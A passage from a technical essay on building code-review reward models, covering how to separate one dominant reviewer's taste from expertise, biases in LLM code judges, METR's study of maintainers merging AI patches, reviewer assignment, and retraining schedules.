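|---|---|---|
| With a request key | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Without a request key | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The request key is worth 1.2 points and A's habit is worth 0.8. The model still ranks the safe function with `return None` above the unsafe one without it, but only by 0.4 points, which corresponds to a 60% probability that the safe function is preferred. If the habit were worth more than the key, the model would rank the unsafe function higher, even though it can charge a customer twice.

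Tests of this kind have exposed strong preferences in language models that judge code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They then changed the solutions in ways that don't affect what the code does, such as replacing variable names with random letters, adding a function that is never called, or adding a comment that says the code is correct.

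Moon and colleagues were right to test judges on both correct and incorrect solutions, because this shows whether a change makes a judge more accurate or just more lenient. With random names in Python code, GPT-4o accepted 87.3% of the correct solutions, up from 84.7%, but rejected only 55.4% of the incorrect ones, down from 63.1%. Adding the unused function made GPT-4o stricter on Python code and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. The judges were from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but the opposite effects are still a good reason to measure each model's preferences instead of assuming them.

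A reward model that sees more than the code needs further tests. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) keeps the code the same and changes the judge's prompt, for instance by stating a preference for Google style and presenting one candidate as matching it. If a reward model's input includes the reviewer's name or earlier discussion, the project can swap the names and check whether the scores change. If the model scores comments, the project can rewrite a colleague's comment in A's usual phrasing, without changing the advice, and compare the scores.

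These tests only cover habits that somebody has listed. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict the labels in a dataset. In a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, the search found length and formatting in one part and markdown headers in another, though nobody had listed these features in advance. A similar search could compare the revisions A asked for with those the colleagues asked for. Any feature it found would still need a paired test, since the model may not have learned every pattern in the data.

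### Telling taste from expertise

A model that fails one of these tests has learned something specific to A, which could be worth keeping. Deciding whether to keep it requires evidence from outside A's comments. A random sample of 100 to 200 of the pairs that changed order in the removal test is a good place to start.

**Test results** are the quickest evidence. If the original version fails a test that the revised version passes, A's request probably fixed a fault. The test should be older than A's comment or written independently. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests included in pull requests can be too strict because they are meant to validate one specific change. If the author updated a test to suit A's revision, the original version would fail it whether or not it had a fault.

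Two versions that both pass the tests may still differ in something important, since few projects have a test for every fault. They may also differ in how easily the code can change later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for merging a change. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to standard error. The output is the same today, but the code assumes that `LOG_WARNING()` will always write to standard error. The criteria treat this as a reason to refuse the change, and the identical output doesn't make that objection a matter of taste.

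**Later defects and reverts** can reveal harm that tests miss. The project can compare how often code that followed A's preference and code that didn't later needed a bug fix or a revert. The comparison should stay within one module, or it will mostly reflect which modules are fragile. Defects are rare, so only large effects will show up. Telling a 5% defect rate from a 4% rate takes about 6,700 functions in each group, while telling 10% from 5% takes about 430. This evidence can therefore confirm that a serious warning was justified, but it will seldom prove that a habit is harmless.

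Whether a pull request was merged is weaker evidence, because a refusal without a stated reason could reflect either the maintainer's knowledge or their taste. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually gave no reason when they closed or flagged a pull request as low-quality AI output. When they did, the reasons ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me".

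**Blind second reviews** are the best evidence about style, and the only practical evidence when no test applies. Two or more colleagues see both versions in random order, without A's name or comment, and say which they prefer and why. They must be allowed to have no preference, since that is probably how B to J feel about `return None`. They then read A's reason, still without the name, and answer again. If a colleague saw nothing wrong at first but is convinced by the explanation about timeouts, they have recognized expertise. If nobody changes their mind, the request is more likely to be taste.

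Lu and colleagues use another check that works well here. They require each benchmark task's author to write a valid solution that differs from the official one. If that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. In the payments project, B could write correct code in a style A would object to, and the reward model should still score it well.

A benchmark like FrontierCode can't replace these reviews. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) covers more repositories and has stricter design criteria than the original, but each repository's maintainers still set its standard. If A wrote the payments project's criteria, a model that had learned A's taste would score very well on them.

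### METR's study of four maintainers

A blind review also has to deal with inconsistent reviewers. The best example of how to do so is a March 2026 study by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The study measured how often maintainers would merge AI-written code that passes the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models from 2024 and 2025: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest.

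The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave the main reason for any refusal. Because they saw several models' attempts at the same issue, METR spread these over separate rounds. It also checked whether earlier attempts affected later decisions and found no sign that they did.

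To measure the noise in these decisions, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of that baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

METR's confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so an adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. Taste is also only part of why maintainers refused 32% of the human patches. They rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many refusals must have been over small matters, and METR concludes that subjectivity plays a part. But the issues were old, the usual automatic checks weren't running, and a project's standards may have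 changed since it merged the patch.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the benchmark than with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers refused some patches over code quality, but others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. So a reviewer's objections to a patch that passes the tests aren't necessarily only about style.

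The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest's large gap could come from the project's standards or from its maintainer. This is the same problem as with A and the payment gateway, and reviewing more patches wouldn't have solved it.

METR calculated its margins of error by resampling patches, which shows how the result might change with other patches but the same four maintainers. A rough calculation that treats the three projects as a random sample gives an average gap of 28 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 61. So the study is strong evidence that these four people reject much of the code that passes the tests, and reasonable evidence that other maintainers would too. The study is not enough to estimate how large the gap is for maintainers in general.

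The trend is even less certain. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the benchmark scores, but called this weak evidence. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* found that a flat line predicted the acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to establish either trend, and much stronger ones have come out since.

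METR divided the scikit-learn patches at random between the two maintainers, so each patch had one reviewer. This saves time, but nobody can tell how often the two would have disagreed about the same patch. To identify taste, a project should have at least two people judge every pair, and show each of them some pairs again a few weeks later. If two reviewers each repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time, most of the disagreement is a real difference between them.

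### What each result suggests

The table is meant for projects that have run the controls described above. No single row is conclusive, and a model can have several of these problems at once.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is much higher per comment than per reviewer | A has most of the training weight, or comments on more predictable matters | Cap each person's total weight, then test again |
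| Accuracy is low for a held-out reviewer, but rises after adding a few of that person's comments | The reviewer has habits or knowledge that the rest of the data lack | Keep that person's comments in training and check them for taste |
| Accuracy stays low after adding them | The judgements are difficult or inconsistent | Get second opinions on a sample before changing any weights |
| Removing A reverses pairs that involve faults, and tests or colleagues support A | The model has learned A's expertise | Keep A's comments on faults at full weight |
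| Removing A reverses pairs that involve style, and colleagues disagree with A or don't care | The model has learned A's taste | Add reviewer terms with equal votes, or leave those pairs out |
| Equivalent code scores differently, but not in the model trained without A | A's comments taught the model a habit | Add pairs that show the colleagues' indifference |
| Equivalent code scores differently in both models | The preference is a project convention, or the model had it before training | Check the style guide and ask colleagues; limiting A won't help |
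| A classifier recognizes A across the project, but not within shared modules | It has recognized the module | Judge taste only in modules with several reviewers |
| Colleagues often disagree with each other in blind reviews | The project has no shared standard on that point | Agree on a rule, or train the model to be indifferent |

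## Gathering wider reviews and updating the weights

Several of these remedies depend on opinions that nobody has recorded. Only A has commented on `return None`, so no weight on A's comments can show what B to J think of it. The project has to ask them, and keep asking as its people, code and tools change.

### Second reviews on a random sample

One way to gather wider reviews is an occasional *second review*. The project picks some pull requests at random, and another reviewer comments on each without seeing what the first reviewer wrote. The choice is random because the existing log isn't a fair sample of the code. *First Come First Served* (2022) found that files shown later in a pull request get fewer comments than files shown earlier, so a file may have no comments just because it was near the bottom of the page.

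The second reviewer needs a private copy of the code as its author first submitted it, since the merged version already includes the changes A asked for. The copy should also leave out comments from AI reviewers. In an experiment with 29 developers, those who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the lines it pointed to (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*).

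Comments from people may influence reviewers less. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review code with or without an earlier comment about a bug. Seeing the comment made no detectable difference for three of the four bugs. The fourth was a missing null check, which reviewers don't usually look for, and the comment helped them find another case. Hiding earlier comments is therefore right for measuring independent opinion, but hiding them in everyday reviews might cause a project to miss some bugs.

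If B's blind review doesn't mention `return None`, B may not mind the line or may not have noticed it. After finishing the blind review, B should therefore see the first reviewer's comments, with the reviewer's name hidden, and mark each one "agree", "don't care" or "disagree". A "don't care" is much better evidence of indifference than B's past approvals.

The project can draw the second reviewer at random from the people who know the module:

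```python
def second_review(first, qualified, rate, rng):
    others = [p for p in qualified if p != first]
    if not others or rng.random() >= rate:
        return None
    return rng.choice(others), rate / len(others)
```

The second value, the probability that this person would get this pull request, is worth storing. If B is one of three candidates in one module and one of eight in another, B's answers will over-represent the first module. Dividing each answer by its probability corrects for this when the project estimates how often B agrees with A. The function never selects a gateway change that A reviewed, because nobody else qualifies.

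### What the sample would cost

Suppose the payments project now merges 1,200 pull requests a year, with two comments on each. Reviewing a 10% sample a second time means 120 extra reviews. The 72 reviews in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues took a little over 50 hours, or about 42 minutes each. At that rate, the extra reviews would take 84 hours a year, or 8.4 hours for each of the ten reviewers.

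*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, so the sample would take each person about one ordinary week of reviewing, spread over a year. It could easily take twice as long, because the programs in the experiment were short and needed no specialist knowledge.

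| Method | Time per year | Opinions gathered |
|---|---|---|
| 120 random second reviews | 84 hours | About 240 comments judged, 7 of them about `return None` |
| 40 chosen pairs about `return None`, two colleagues each | Under 3 hours | 80, all about `return None` |

The second row assumes two minutes per pair. Chosen pairs settle a known dispute in less time, but somebody has to suspect the dispute first. The random sample can reveal habits nobody thought to test. About half of its 240 comments would be A's, which is enough to estimate how often colleagues agree with A to within about nine percentage points.

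### Spreading the ordinary reviews

A project can also change who does the first review. Hajari and colleagues simulated this using the history of the five open-source projects they studied. For each pull request, they replaced one randomly chosen reviewer with the top-ranked person under a given rule, and credited that person with the knowledge gained. They replaced the same reviewers under every rule, so differences in the results come from the rules.

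They measured three outcomes each quarter. *Expertise* is the share of files under review that the reviewers had already changed or reviewed. *Workload concentration* is the Gini coefficient of reviews. *Files at risk* are those that at most one active developer knows. The table gives the average change in each outcome from what actually happened.

| Rule for choosing the reviewer | Expertise | Workload concentration | Files at risk |
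|---|---|---|---|
| Has reviewed these files most | +15% | +7% | +60% |
| Would learn the most new files | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| Has contributed most, and most regularly, in the past year | +16% | +13% | −18% |
| WhoDo: recent experience, adjusted for open reviews | +7% | −11% | +46% |
| SofiaWL: the combined method | +3% | −12% | −28% |

The first rule uses review ownership, which is also the basis of some experience weights. A project that used it for both would get more comments from its busiest reviewers and also give each of those comments more weight.

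Surprisingly, sending reviews to learners put more files at risk, because many of them were short-term contributors whose knowledge left with them. SofiaWL avoids this when a change includes a file that two or fewer people know by picking a committed contributor who is likely to stay and would learn from the review. Otherwise it uses WhoDo.

The 60% rise in files at risk is an average, and individual projects range from 8% in Kubernetes to 147% in Roslyn. SofiaWL's average 12% cut in concentration depends on using a threshold of two people. The cut shrinks to 3% with a threshold of one and 2% with a threshold of three.

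In the payments project, a 12% cut would lower the Gini coefficient from 0.57 to 0.50. If colleagues took over A's reviews in proportion to what they already do, A's share of new comments would fall from 50% to about 39%. But A's 5,000 old comments would remain in the dataset, so after a year and 2,400 new comments, A would still have written 48% of the total and the project would still need a cap.

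### What happened when Meta tried it

The simulations assume that the person the rule picks will do the review. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption at Meta, where a tool suggests five reviewers and the code's author chooses. In an experiment with 28,000 authors, half saw the five names reordered to favor people with less review work.

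The workload of the top-ranked person fell by 18%, compared with the 73% predicted by a test on past reviews, and the workload of the top three did not change significantly. Code authors skipped suggested reviewers who had time but didn't know the code, and the share of changes on which they clicked the first name fell from 30% to 20%. Rigby and colleagues write that this "threatens the conclusions" of the simulations by Hajari and colleagues, who include Rigby.

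Random assignment worked better. When an author asked a whole team for a review, Meta assigned one of the three top-ranked people at random. Time in review fell by 11.6%, with no detectable difference in how long reviewers spent looking at each change. Meta wanted faster reviews and didn't report how this affected the range of people who comment. Still, random assignment sends similar code to different reviewers, which provides the overlap needed to distinguish a reviewer's taste from the subject area of the code they review.

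The payments project could do the same in the four modules that several people know. In the gateway, a colleague could review first and A second, so that the colleague would learn the module and A's warnings would still reach the author. Basing the experience weight on ownership at the time of the comment would rightly give the colleague's early comments a low weight.

### When people leave and scores go out of date

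Hajari and colleagues treat a developer as having left after four quarters without a contribution. That works for studying history, but a project that waited a year would train several models before noticing A's departure. It would be better to ask whether A has left after one quarter without comments.

A's old comments are just as expert after A leaves. The warning about double charging stays correct as long as the gateway handles timeouts the same way. A's views on style should count for less sooner, since A will no longer read the code. In a model with reviewer terms, the project can keep A's comments about faults at full weight and give A no vote in the final average.

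The people who take over have the opposite problem, because their all-time ownership rises slowly. Suppose A commented on half of the project's first 5,000 pull requests and B on 15%. A leaves, and B comments on half of the next 1,200. B's ownership is then (750 + 600)/6,200, or 22%. Under the exponential formula, A's last comments would weigh about 1.3 times as much as B's current ones. If ownership counted only the past year, B's would also be 50% and the weights would be equal.

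Meta had a similar problem with an older recommender, which relied on who had last edited the lines in a change. Engineers complained about incorrect requests, and Rigby and colleagues found that the recommender was suggesting people who had moved to other projects.

A model also goes out of date when people start using it on different code. The software company Atlassian uses a small language model, called a *comment ranker*, to decide which of its AI reviewer's comments to post. Engineers trained the ranker to predict whether the code's author would change the line a comment was about. In the first set of repositories, authors did so after about 40% of posted comments. When Atlassian extended the tool to all its internal repositories, the rate fell to about 33%. It returned to about 40% after Atlassian retrained the ranker on about 53,000 comments from all the repositories, up from about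 10,000 comments before.

That is good practical evidence for retraining when a model is used on new code, although it doesn't show whether the amount of data or its variety mattered more. The kind of change also mattered, since the rate stayed steady when Atlassian switched the model that wrote the comments from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5 without retraining the ranker.

### When authors and coding agents adapt to the model

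Atlassian's ranker is trained on comments that people saw, and it also selects which comments they see. If an early version wrongly rejects a type of comment, later versions will get few examples that could correct the mistake. Posting a small random share of the rejected comments would supply more of these examples.

A reward model can create a tighter loop. Suppose the payments project trains a coding agent with a reward model that has learned A's dislike of `return None`. The agent stops writing the line, so reviewers stop seeing it and A stops asking for its deletion. A's share of new comments falls and the effective number of reviewers rises. These measures appear to improve even though nearly all the merged code now follows A's taste, which the next model may learn as a project convention.

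Researchers haven't traced that whole loop, but there is evidence that contributors respond to automated reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who started using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. The adopters then handled 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. People's pull requests also became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files.

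Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors tailor their work to the AI's feedback. The smaller pull requests fit that explanation, but the study didn't measure whether people copied the AI's preferences about code. The maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, perhaps because they expected more work.

Comments from AI reviewers could narrow the training data in another way. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared feedback from people and AI agents in 278,790 review conversations. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while people also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. If agents gradually replaced people in the dataset, it would lose some of that variety.

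The project can limit these loops by keeping some reviews outside them. For a tenth of its pull requests, it could hide the model's scores and any AI comments until a person has finished reviewing, then give these reviews priority in retraining. For some of those requests, the coding agent should submit a valid solution that the reward model ranked lower, so reviewers still see code with `return None` in it. The project should also record, with every stored comment, the version of any model that wrote, scored or reviewed the code.

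### Whether overloaded reviewers leave a different signal

Review queues grew quickly in 2026, and the best evidence of how this affects comments comes from one company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm that had set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the firm announcing this goal, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and the human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment.

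Reverts and fixes after merging didn't rise, so the lighter reviews did no obvious damage to the code. But they make a lack of comments harder to interpret. When reviewers have half as much time for each change, their approval of a function with `return None` is even weaker evidence that they accept that line.

It is less clear which kinds of comment remain. Busy reviewers might save their time for serious faults, which would make the remaining comments more valuable, or they might comment only on things they can spot in seconds, such as names and layout. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of those asked said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, which favors the first possibility. But developers also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and these reports do not measure the comments themselves.

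An expert's review comments can change while their expertise stays the same, as happened at Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026), maintainer Andrew Lamb reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. Lamb now uses GitHub's "Request changes" button "far more liberally", often on pull requests that someone else has already approved. One of them shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before it was merged. A model trained on these records could represent this as a rise in Lamb's standards, although much of the change is in which pull requests arrive and how Lamb handles them.

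Lamb has also changed which code gets attention. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) gives priority to pull requests from people who use the software, earlier contributors and established accounts, and to those that others have approved. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but comments on newcomers' code will become rarer, and a model may then judge that code poorly.

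Reviewers may also treat identical code differently depending on where they think it came from. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents' willingness to review them depended on whether a person had explained the change, tested it and taken responsibility for it. A reward model given only the code can't account for these factors, so it may treat a harsh review of a careless submission as a judgement on the code's style.

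Some of the review opinions in overloaded projects also come partly from AI. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, in which three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet submissions. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly approve changes, seemingly just because an agent has approved them.

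Overload probably changes how reliable a reviewer's comments are, but it may make them more reliable in some projects and less reliable in others. A project can find out by recording how many reviews each person had open when they wrote a comment, then comparing that person's comments from busy and quiet weeks. If second reviewers agree with 70% of A's comments from quiet weeks and only 50% from busy ones, A's comments from busy weeks should get less weight. Without such a comparison, it is safer to leave the weights alone.

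### When to recompute the weights

A quarterly check suits a project of this size. With 600 new comments per quarter, a fall in accuracy of about six points would be large enough to distinguish from chance. A monthly check would have only 200 comments, so the fall would have to be about ten points, and a drop like Atlassian's could go unnoticed. The thresholds below are starting points, since nobody appears to have tested such a schedule on review data.

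| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every quarter | Merge duplicate accounts, recompute ownership and reviewer shares, and reapply the caps. Test the current model on the new comments before training on them |
| Every year | Repeat the removal test and the paired style tests, and review the results of the year's second reviews |
| Accuracy falls by six points, overall or for a group of reviewers | Find out which modules or reviewers account for it, then retrain |
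| Someone with over 10% of the training weight leaves or changes teams | Recompute everyone's ownership over the past year and remove that person's vote on style |
| The model reaches new repositories | Collect comments there and retrain before relying on its scores |
| The project adopts a new coding agent or AI reviewer | Mark the date in the data and enlarge the sample of reviews without AI comments |
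| The share of approvals without comments moves by ten points | Stop using approvals as evidence of indifference until second reviews confirm it |
| The style guide changes | Remove or relabel pairs that contradict the new rule |

The project doesn't need to retrain the model every time it recalculates the weights. If the reviewer shares have moved by only a percentage point or two and accuracy is steady, retraining would mostly add random variation. When the project does retrain, it should compare the old and new models on the latest blind second reviews, which neither model was trained on. Ordinary comments are a poor test because the old model influenced which code the reviewers saw.
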